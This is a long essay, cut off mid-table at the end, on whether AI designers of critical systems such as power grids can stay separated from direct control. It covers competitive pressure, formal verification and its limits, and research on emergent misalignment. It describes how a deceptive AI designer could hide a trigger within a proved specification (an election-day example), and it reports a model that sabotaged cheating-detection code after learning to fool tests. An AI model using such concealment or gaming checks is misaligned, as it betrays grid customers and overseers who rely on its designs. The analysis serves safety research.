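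Gwern argues that an AI learns more when it can act. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so on this argument it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to tell when acting doesn't help. It should do better where acting does help.

For example, suppose engineers know that an old breaker fails at some load between 0 and 100 MW and want to find that load to the nearest megawatt. If they fix the tests in advance at 1 MW, 2 MW and so on, they need 99. A learner that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and needs only seven. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which learned to play like a professional from records of human games but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

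But choosing tests is different from running a grid. Most of the actions Gwern lists happen inside the AI or during its training, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which examples to learn from. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nobody. An AI designer could do all of this in a simulator, and operators could give it the records of every real shortage. The learning claim therefore threatens separation only if the simulator leaves out something so important that a good design requires experiments on the live system. That is more likely for a grid, whose customers can behave unexpectedly, than for Go, whose rules are known exactly.

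Gwern was also struck by how well GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, could imitate an agent. This suggests that a model can acquire a lot of ability without acting on the world, and that an operator could turn a capable design model into an agent with little more than a prompt and a connection to the relays.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, explains why the AI designer might itself recommend being given direct control. The best plan makes good use of all available resources, and the AI is one of the most useful. An honest answer to "How can we shed load with the least harm?" might therefore be "Let me do it". The AI could give that answer without wanting power. A specification that demands a fixed rule would exclude this option, but the board would know it was turning down something that performs better.

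### A game between two operators

An invented game shows how operators who understand the danger could still give up separation. Two neighbouring grid operators compete for factories and data centres, which can choose where to build. If both keep separation, each earns 10. An operator that adopts direct control gains 4, because it can run its grid closer to the limit and attract customers, and its rival loses 4. Direct control also brings a 5% chance of a disaster on the adopter's grid that does 100 worth of damage. The adopter bears 20% of that damage and the public bears the rest.

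The expected damage is 5% of 100, or 5, of which the adopter bears 1 and the public bears 4. The table shows one operator's expected earnings.

| | Rival keeps separation | Rival adopts direct control |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator keeps separation** | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| **Operator adopts direct control** | 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 | 10 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 9 |

Each operator gets 3 more by adopting direct control, whatever its rival does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps separation, and 9 instead of 6 if the rival also adopts direct control. Both operators therefore adopt it and end up with 9 each, although they would have had 10 each if both had kept separation. The public has no say in these decisions and faces an expected loss of 8.

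The result changes if the adopter has to pay for more of the damage. An adopter that bears a share s of the damage gains 4 from adoption and loses 5 × s, so adoption leaves it worse off once s is more than 80%. If it bears all the damage, it earns 9 instead of 10 when its rival keeps separation, and 5 instead of 6 when its rival adopts direct control. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes could therefore preserve separation.

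But liability works only if the operator can pay and takes the risk seriously. If an operator would go bankrupt after paying 60, its expected loss is only 3, however much it legally owes. If it believes the chance of disaster is 2% instead of 5%, it expects to lose only 2 even under full liability. In both cases, it still expects to profit from adoption.

Operators that deal with each other for many years have another reason to avoid direct control. Suppose one adopts it and the other follows a year later. The first is 3 better off in the first year but 1 worse off in every later year, so by the end of the fifth year it has lost more than it gained. Two patient operators could therefore keep separation if each can see what the other is doing, but an AI's connection to the relays may be easy to hide.

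The result of the game depends on the gain of 4 from direct control. If a fixed rule performed as well, the gain would be zero and neither operator would have a reason to take the risk. Gwern's arguments are reasons to expect the gain to grow as AI improves.

### Selection without a decision

The operators in the game work out what is best for them. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the outcome could be the same even if nobody did. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes an argument that can be set out as follows, with the premise it most depends on in italics:

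1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what works.
3. Some kinds of system spread faster than others.
4. *Competition is strong enough to override people's efforts to choose safe systems.*
5. Systems that gain influence at people's expense tend to spread fastest.

Conclusion: the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the first three as the conditions for natural selection, and they are easy to accept for AI. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, regardless of the intention behind it. An AI deeply embedded in a company's daily work, even one with no drive to survive, is likely to stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. Under separation, an AI lacks this protection because the operator can switch it off as soon as it delivers a design.

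Selection can also spread direct control without any company changing its policy. Suppose there are ten companies of equal size, and only one uses direct control. If that company grows by 30% a year while the others stay the same size, it will be bigger than the other nine combined after nine years.

Hendrycks expects human oversight to disappear gradually. People will check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, they will drop the checks to save money. He sees the same trend in how developers build AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later turned to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand.

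Similar pressure could act on the designs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be less interpretable. A board that always adopts the load-shedding program with the best test results might find the programs harder to read every year, so that it would still make every decision but understand less of what it approved.

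The premise about competition is weaker for many critical systems than for ordinary businesses. Households can't usually switch to another regional grid, so an operator that keeps separation may not lose customers. If a regulator licenses only fixed procedures, those will spread, just as tameness can spread when dog breeders select for it. Hendrycks himself allows that unprecedented coordination could stop selection. That coordination would have to include countries, which also compete and have no regulator above them.

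### Whether governments would step in

A law could make operators pay for the damage they cause or simply ban direct control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to doubt that governments would keep such a law. Ammann is one of the co-authors. Their argument has four main premises:

1. *Economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation.*
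2. AI will do more and more of this work better or more cheaply, and organisations that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.
3. As the dependence ends, people lose much of their power to make these systems serve them.
4. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, because companies can use wealth from AI to shape laws and public opinion.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

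Suppose a country requires a human board to approve every load-shedding rule. Operators that want direct control lobby against the requirement, and neighbouring countries without one attract the data centres. If the government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it has less to fear from voters who object. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to give citizens less say. Having the state redistribute AI profits could make matters worse, since people would then depend on the state for income even though it no longer needed their support.

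Part of the argument applies even if separation lasts. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people are protected partly because human officials apply the law with discretion and because police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. A deterministic procedure removes this protection as thoroughly as direct AI control does. If a benefits office runs on rules that an AI wrote and a parliament adopted, no clerk is in a position to object to an unjust decision. Under Rivelli's scheme, humans still decide whether to deploy a procedure, but officials can no longer refuse to apply it in individual cases.

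The italicised premise is hard to test, as Kulveit and colleagues recognise, because nobody has seen a society that doesn't need human labour. Oil states are an imperfect guide because they differ from industrial democracies in many other ways. Pensioners are some evidence against the premise. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies compete for their votes, which suggests that voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have their own reasons to defend pensions.

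Two later papers add conditions to the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegating work to AI isn't enough to disempower people, who may still have real decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Design-control separation is meant to preserve these things, so the disagreement is about whether they would survive the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

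### Speed

Aguirre thinks people could lose control even of an AI that wanted to obey them. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre makes several arguments about superintelligence. Two of them, on speed and on competition, combine as follows:

1. People control an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on it, override its decisions and shut it down.
2. A superintelligent AI would work too fast, and on too much at once, for people to follow.
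3. *Competition will prevent people from slowing it down to a pace they can follow.*

Conclusion: people would have little real control, even over a loyal AI.

Aguirre compares the people in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. During the chief executive's eight-hour day, each employee works 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks, so the staff have to make most decisions without asking. Aguirre says superintelligent systems might be hundreds of times faster than people. In another comparison, a newly created AGI is devoted to its creator, but the creator is a potted fern that has left some notes and can answer one question a week. Aguirre asks whether the fern is truly in control.

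Under separation, people can study a design for as long as they like before deciding whether to adopt it. Speed is still a problem, because a fast AI can produce far more designs than people can review. Suppose a power grid's board can study 20 designs a year, which is as many as human engineers used to submit, and an AI that works 50 times as fast submits 1,000. The board can leave 980 of them unread and keep full control over what it adopts, but it then misses any improvements those designs contain. It loses control only if it approves designs it hasn't studied or lets another AI choose for it.

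Speed alone therefore makes separation a greater disadvantage, to a degree that depends on the task, but doesn't make it impossible. A reader's comment at Understanding AI contrasts company investments, where a slow decision does little harm, with protecting a client as a bodyguard, where any delay is dangerous if the attacker's AI acts without human approval. Rules approved in advance can help a bodyguard too, as Drexler argues about military responses, but an intelligent attacker will look for situations that the rules don't cover. Load shedding is an easier case because accidents such as a tree breaking a power line aren't planned to get around the rules.

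According to *Control Inversion*, controlled superintelligence might still be possible if developers built formally verified systems with extreme care and made them more capable only gradually. This approach resembles the more cautious versions of separation, but Aguirre thinks it would require an almost complete reversal of how companies now develop AI.

### Where the sceptics part

People who expect separation to fail have proposed different responses. In 2012, Yudkowsky wanted specialists to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. He and Nate Soares now call for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's companion page *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI to be more effective makes it more like an agent, and that companies are also deliberately building agents because their customers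 want them. Aguirre would stop short of AGI but allow less powerful tools.

A halt has to restrain the same competitors as separation does, so these sceptics need a reason to think it would hold better. They can point out that under separation the powerful AI already exists, and any operator can give it control by connecting it to the grid. In the two-operator game, an operator can always take the gain of 4 by doing so. A halt removes that option for everyone. It may also be easier to enforce, because training the most powerful models takes large data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than a hidden connection in one control room.

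Others think such AI agents are coming regardless and want to make sure the agents' goals are good. *AGI isn't just a technology* accepts Gwern's arguments and finds it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of building fully agentic AI. If researchers could align the AI in control with human interests well enough to cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 0.5%, the two operators would earn 9.9 each instead of 9, and the public's expected loss would fall from 8 to 0.8. Giving up separation would then do little harm. But if the research failed and the operators wrongly believed it had succeeded, they would adopt direct control with even less hesitation.

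*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers a more surprising response, which is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on language models that only make plans. It warns that these models' planning ability builds up unused, and that the first capable agent could then use all of it at once. On this view, a long separation might make its eventual end more dangerous, because the AI that took control would have much better plans to draw on.

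Kulveit and colleagues think well-aligned AI isn't enough either. The 9.9 in the game is based only on earnings and disasters, so it would be the same if the operators no longer needed anyone's consent. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and governments to limit how much AI accumulates and strengthen human control over institutions. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

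## Can people check what the AI designed?

Separation is worth defending against competition only if people can tell a good design from a bad one. If the grid's board can't, keeping the AI away from the relays achieves little, because the relays will do whatever the AI put into its program. Machine-checked proof is the best tool the board has, but it protects customers only if four things are true:

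- The specification matches what people meant.
- The world model fits the real grid.
- The proof is about that specification, not a weaker one.
- The compiler and the hardware do what the proof assumes.

Suppose the specification has a 90% chance of being right and each of the other three conditions has a 99% chance of holding, independently of the rest. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.99³, or about 87%. Removing all doubt about the proof raises this to 88%, while halving the risk of a wrong specification raises it to 92%. Better proofs therefore help less and less once the specification is the condition most likely to fail.

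### How a proved program can still do harm

The least-load program provably spares the hospital on feeder H and covers the shortage whenever feeders A, B and C carry enough load to do so. Suppose that C also supplies several patients on home dialysis. In a 55 MW shortage, the program disconnects C alone, because C's 60 MW is the smallest load that covers the shortage. The patients' machines stop mid-treatment. Both proofs are still valid and the equipment worked correctly, but the people who wrote the specification didn't know about the patients.

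Once somebody notices, the repair is easy. With s as the shortage, D as the feeders the program disconnects and L as their combined load, the specification needs one more property:

```
Patients:  C is in D only if L({A, B}) < s.
```

In a 55 MW shortage, the program now has to disconnect A and B, which together carry 90 MW. That is 30 MW more than before, so other households lose power to protect the patients. If the shortage exceeds 90 MW, no program can cover it without disconnecting C, and the board might decide to give the patients batteries. But the board would first need to know about the patients, either from a register of medical equipment or from somebody who knows the district.

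The world model can fail in a similar way. Suppose a crew connects the hospital to feeder C for a week while repairing feeder H. The program still never disconnects H, as the proof guarantees, but the hospital loses power when the program disconnects C.

Hardware faults can also break a proof's assumptions. Suppose the program stores the four feeders as A = 00, B = 01, C = 10 and H = 11. If a fault flips the last digit of C, the relays receive 11 and disconnect the hospital. The proof relies on memory keeping what the program writes there. Attackers can sometimes cause such faults by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, a technique called Rowhammer. Engineers can defend against a single flip by using the codes 000, 011, 101 and 110 instead. Changing any one digit then gives a code that no feeder has, so the relays can reject it.

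Of the four conditions, progress has been clearest on the one about compilers and hardware. The Signal project proved its properties down to machine instructions, so the proof didn't depend on a compiler being correct. Nothing comparable exists for finding requirements that people forgot to state.

### Proofs of almost nothing

A valid proof can also establish much less than its reader assumes. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when an AI writes the specification as well as the program and the proof.

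They rebuilt an earlier team's method for generating verified Python programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The model first writes each program in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and software then translates it into Python. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result. Without one, Dafny still checks other things, such as whether the program eventually stops, but not whether the answer is right.

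The model made ten attempts at every problem in three sets of programming exercises. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many programs Dafny accepted, how many of those had an `ensures` clause, and how many had one that referred to a separately written specification.

| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with an ensures clause | Accepted programs tied to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
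| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The 99.1% figure for HumanEval is misleading on its own, because about 95% of the accepted programs came with no general statement of what a correct answer is.

The model was probably copying the earlier team's example prompt, which contains no ensures clause and lists test cases instead. Dafny assumes these test cases hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results, not the earlier team's method. They also warn that their own check is crude. It only looks for the name of a separately defined condition, so it rejects a meaningful condition that the model wrote directly into the program and accepts a named condition that is always true.

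They illustrate the danger with a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. A load-shedding program that never disconnects anything would satisfy a requirement that the disconnected load be at least zero.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, in which seven AI agents divide the work and the software rejects any proof without a link to a separate specification. This time the programs were in Rust. On one set of exercises, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, but 124 of those (11.5%) failed tests the agents had not seen. On a second set, 229 of 1,545 fully verified programs (14.8%) failed.

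These failures may come from weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or faulty tests, and the totals don't show how many came from each. The experiments also cover only one model and short exercises.

On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then put these programs through stricter checks, which included running each specification on right and wrong answers to see whether it distinguished between them. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed. Many of the others may work correctly, but their proofs are weaker evidence of that than they appear.

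The grid's board can avoid the problem in the table by writing the specification itself and accepting only proofs about that exact text. Vericoding already works this way, since the AI receives the specification and can't change it. Writing the specification itself doesn't prevent the failures in the Rust experiments, because a person can write a weak specification as easily as an AI can. But the board could also use the stricter check, by listing bad outcomes, such as disconnecting C in a 55 MW shortage, and checking whether the specification forbids each one. That would expose the missing dialysis clause if someone put such a case on the list.

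### A table too large to read

Aviation offers the strongest precedent for checking a design that nobody can read. ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to tell pilots when to climb or descend. Its engineers described how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the best advice for every situation in advance. In flight, the aircraft's computer looks up this advice in a fixed table. Authorities certify the finished equipment, as they do other aircraft systems.

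The table is far too large for a person to inspect. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that it has 29,212,664 regions, so a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead proved a simpler formula for when a given piece of advice is safe. They could then compare the table's advice with the formula.

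A simplified encounter shows what such a formula does. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, 3,150 metres apart, and close at 200 metres per second. Suppose they are safe as long as they are at least 150 metres apart horizontally or 30 metres apart vertically. They have (3,150 − 150)/200 = 15 seconds before they need the vertical gap. The system advises one pilot to climb at 5 metres per second. If the pilot takes r seconds to react and the aircraft then climbs at once, the advice is safe when

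```
5 × (15 − r) ≥ 30,   that is, when r ≤ 9.
```

With a reaction time of 5 seconds, the gap is 50 metres and the advice is safe, but with 10 seconds, the gap is 25 metres and the advice is unsafe. The formula covers every reaction time at once, and similar formulas can cover every distance and speed.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the realistic case, in which aircraft accelerate and the system can give many kinds of advice. An earlier paper from the same project, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared the theorem with the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with the theorem.

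Some conflicts may not lead to a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that the basic formula counts advice as safe only if the pilot will never need another instruction. The real system can strengthen its advice a few seconds later. Engineers can still use the conflicts to decide where to look in a table that no one could read in full.

The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts. The early proofs also assumed that a single decision-maker controlled the encounter. In the example, if the other aircraft also climbs, at 3 metres per second, it gains 45 metres in 15 seconds and the gap shrinks from 50 metres to 5. The 2021 study therefore used a mathematical game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions and may make things worse out of confusion.

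The original proof also took people hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The study's method automates one part of the work, deriving a usable formula from the aircraft's path. AI that writes proofs could presumably speed up more of the work.

ACAS X shows that people can check important facts about a fixed design without understanding all of it, and that these checks find real problems. It is a weaker precedent for trusting designs from advanced AI. Its table came from dynamic programming, a decades-old mathematical method that works backwards from possible outcomes to the best choice at each step. Because this method only maximizes a score, it can exploit a mistake in the model it is given. An advanced AI might also have information about who will review its design and what they tend to overlook, which dynamic programming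 lacks.

### A designer that may want to deceive

Rivelli treats unreliable code and deliberate deception separately. On unreliable code, he says simply asking a language model for an algorithm to run a nuclear power plant would be irresponsible. He wants engineers to test each module alone, then the modules together, then the whole system, including with simulated faults and hostile inputs. They would also prove the most critical parts correct and send the design back for repeated rounds of correction. He doesn't claim this achieves certainty.

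These are standard methods for finding honest mistakes, which tend to show up in ordinary use. A deliberate flaw can be much harder to find. Suppose a load-shedding program works correctly except when the shortage is exactly 73,218 kilowatts, when it disconnects nothing. There are 150,001 possible whole-kilowatt readings from 0 to 150 MW, so a thousand random tests would have less than a 1% chance of including that one. Trying to prove that the program always covers the shortage would expose the flaw, because the proof would fail for that reading.

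A better deception would stay within the specification. On election days, the program could cut off C whenever it had a choice, because most people on C support one party. It would still cover every shortage and spare the hospital, so every proof would succeed. The board could require the program's choice to depend only on the size of the shortage and the load on each feeder, which engineers can also prove. The program then couldn't use the date. It might still detect an election day from an unusual pattern of electricity use, but the AI would have much less room to hide a trigger.

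Rivelli admits that no arrangement can guarantee safety against a sufficiently capable and deceptive AGI. He argues that mediated control still reduces the danger, mainly because the program that runs has no capacity for deception. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because a program with no intentions of its own can still carry out its designer's intentions, as the election example shows.

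He also hopes to shape the AI designer by training it mainly on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It would then learn less about manipulation and power, so he expects it to behave more like a specialised tool.

### Can technical training make a model worse?

Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, is a reason to doubt this. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The training data contained nothing about hurting people. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

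In a second version of the data, the assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the users had asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. The model trained on this data didn't become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. What the code implies about its writer seems to matter, since an assistant that quietly sabotages its users is likely to be malicious in other ways.

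This means that under Rivelli's proposal, purely technical data can still shape a model's character. Real code collections contain many security holes, though most are honest mistakes. Training by trial and error carries a similar risk. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the tests also became more willing to deceive in other situations. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of trials. A grid operator who rewards an AI for designs that pass the checks could likewise teach it to cheat and deceive.

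Not all of the evidence counts against Rivelli. All these models had been trained on a large part of the internet before the extra training. OpenAI researchers who studied the effect in 2025 linked it to internal features that were also active on text quoting morally dubious characters. If a model can imitate villains only when its training data describes them, a model trained only on technical material might have none to imitate. The same researchers found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect. Nobody seems to have tested Rivelli's idea properly, by training a powerful model from the start on technical material alone.

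Such a model would also have less information about how people live, which is a disadvantage in a designer. It would be less likely to raise the question of who depends on the electricity from feeder C. The board would have some protection against deception, but less help in finding what the specification leaves out.

### How far can proofs reach?

Tegmark and Omohundro, and Dalrymple and colleagues, want proofs to protect people from dangers as broad as engineered viruses and rogue AI. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a reply to both groups, is the most detailed criticism of these broad hopes for proof.

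Dickson's central point is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. That could rule out certain design errors, but it couldn't guarantee a landing. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If verification removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would still be about 40%.

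Dickson also thinks the worst dangers are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, someone would have to predict what a new virus does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to model a body don't exist either. Google's map of one cubic millimetre of brain, a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 million gigabytes.

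Even a valid proof about a machine may not help its buyer, who can't easily confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continual physical inspections. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the biology alone would take something like a thousand years of progress. He supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

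Defenders have several replies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme, relies on world models that can be true without being exact because they allow a range of values, like the one that let feeder C carry anything from −10 to 60 MW.

It is hard to keep the range narrow enough to be useful. One critic, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, commented on Ammann's reply and doubts that anyone can find models of complex situations that are both true and informative. This doubt seems justified for human psychology, because a model that allows for everything a person might do after reading a message rules out almost nothing. But engineers can set useful limits on electrical loads because they know what the cables and transformers can carry.

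Monitoring a running system is meant to detect when the world model behind the system's guarantee stops being right, so it has a purpose even if the guarantee is real. The same critic thinks a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

Agustin Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson criticizes a promise of zero failures, while Dalrymple and colleagues allow guarantees that only limit the probability of harm. Dickson answers that for the gravest dangers the limit would have to be almost zero anyway. His answer is reasonable when an attacker can keep trying. If a DNA synthesis machine wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A power grid faces accidents more often than attacks, so a small but known risk of failure can be acceptable there.

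Replying to Hatfield-Dodds in the comments on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to judge whether a DNA sequence is harmful. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine refuses all others. This goal is much more realistic and resembles proving that a program never disconnects H. However, the board would still have to make the hard biological judgement, and no check would catch a mistake in its list.

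Omohundro also points out that engineers can't model every atom in a bridge, yet their rules produce bridges that stand for centuries. Another participant in the discussion replied that these rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still build in a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that current practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and for that reason he wants to replace it with proofs that cover every possible attack of a given kind.

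The bridge argument shows why the designer's motives matter even when people check its work. Rules for honest engineers can leave a great deal unsaid, but a hostile designer could exploit any omission.

Dickson is persuasive about viruses and misinformation, but his critique weakens the case for separation much less on a power grid. Engineers built the grid to be predictable, they can measure the loads that matter, and designs have to meet a limited set of requirements. Dickson himself expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment. He also predicted that AI would help much more with writing proofs than with building models and specifications. The Signal project two years later fits that prediction well, since experts still had to review every specification.

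### What would settle the question

The critic who commented on Ammann's reply called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. Another commenter thought this unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. The request is still reasonable, because ARIA's application projects have not yet reported a certified controller in a real critical system.

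A useful demonstration would have to test the specification and the reviewers as well as the proof. Just as the Signal team put old bugs back into the code, a grid operator could take the specification of a load-shedding scheme that its engineers know well and secretly remove requirements, such as the one that protects the dialysis patients. An AI would then design a program for each weakened specification, with instructions to do as much hidden harm as the remaining requirements allow. Reviewers would receive the program, its proof and a simulator, and decide whether to adopt the program. They should also see some designs made in good faith, since reviewers who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

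If the reviewers caught all 60 independently planted flaws, the operator could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. A team that missed 5% would catch all 60 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046). The operator could repeat the test with rival AI models as critics, and with a neural network in place of readable code, to learn how much each change affects the result.

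The operator would learn the most by repeating the test with every new generation of AI designer. If reviewers and their AI critics kept finding the flaws as the designer improved, that would give real support to Drexler's confidence in checking by rivals. A steady fall in their success rate would make a strong case for Aguirre's proposal to limit the designer too, and the operator would have seen the decline in a simulator before it affected any customers.

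## Can fixed procedures do the job?

An operator who trusts the checks may still abandon separation if a fixed procedure performs much worse than an AI in direct control. In the game between two grid operators, the only temptation to do so was the gain of 4 from direct control. In practice, the size of the gain depends on the task, and few people have measured it.

### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

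Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how an AI found a better rule for choosing machines. The system, also called AlphaEvolve, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results with automatic tests, and includes high-scoring programs in the prompts for later rounds. For Borg, the test was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's fleet.

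The rule that came out is one formula. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory:

```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, among other considerations. Take a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
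|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| 4 cores, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 | 2 cores, 72 GB |
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 cores, 72 GB |

The second machine comes last because the job would leave it with 72 GB of memory and only two cores to use it. The terms m/c and c/m produce this result because they add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. An engineer can work this out by hand. She can also see that the formula would divide by zero for a job that needs no memory, though Borg may never receive such a job.

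The formula beat Google's existing rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, so engineers installed it across the fleet. Later measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. It had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

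Novikov and colleagues preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. They report that the code performed better and was also easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. If so, Google gave up no performance to get readable code. But they give no figures for this comparison (the 0.7% is the gain over Google's old rule), so outsiders can't tell how good the network was or how much effort went into it.

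The task also suits a short rule. Only two quantities matter, and Borg has already ruled out every machine that can't run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job where it won't fit.

Since then, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has refined the rules that Spanner, a Google database, uses to reorganise its stored data, cutting extra writing by 20%. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, in two days instead of months.

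On power grids, however, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network. The network solves a standard planning problem, which is how to set generators and voltages so that supply meets demand at low cost without overloading any line. It found a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. So in the application closest to the example grid, the AI produced a better neural network, and ordinary software still has to handle the cases the network gets wrong.

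Evidence from outside Google is weaker. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) reviews 14 systems in which language models plan how computing clusters divide up their work. Only one, Google's AlphaEvolve, is reported to have been deployed in production. Most of the other results come from simulators, and several studies found that the AI had exploited flaws in the test instead of writing a better rule.

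### A good average can hide bad days

Even an honest test can reward the wrong thing. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write rules for accepting requests to an AI server. The server has limited room in each batch, and the number of requests still to come is unknown. The baseline accepted requests in order of arrival. The researchers used two days of records from Microsoft's Azure cloud to design the rules and five later days to test them.

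| Rule | Average gain over the baseline | Request streams on which it did worse | Result on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, scored on the average | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| AI-written, scored on the worst 5% | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| Human-designed | 6.2% | None | 2.4% better |

The rules in the top row turned away small requests to save room for valuable ones. That worked when many requests followed, but when few did, the saved room stayed empty. Because the rules were code, Karimi and colleagues could find the cause by reading them. One threshold depended on a forecast of how many requests were still to come.

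For a power grid, the middle row is the better rule, although its average gain is less than half that of the top row. On two other tasks, though, the rules scored on the worst 5% also had the better average. Karimi and colleagues also tested finished rules on fresh workloads. In 24 of 35 attempts, they could state with 99% confidence that the new rule beat the baseline both on average and where the baseline fell furthest short of the best possible result. That confidence holds only if future workloads resemble the ones they tested.

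### Turning a network into a tree

Engineers who already have a good network can try to translate it into something readable, often a *decision tree*, a set of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. A tree with six questions about the size of the shortage perfectly reproduces the network that always disconnects the least load that covers the shortage, as long as feeders A, B and C carry exactly 50, 40 and 60 MW. The table compares this tree with simpler rules, assuming that all shortages up to 150 MW are equally likely.

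| Rule | Where its choice changes | Average load disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order A, B, C | 50, 90 MW | 101 MW |
| Same, but only A and C from 90 to 110 MW | 50, 90, 110 MW | 95 MW |
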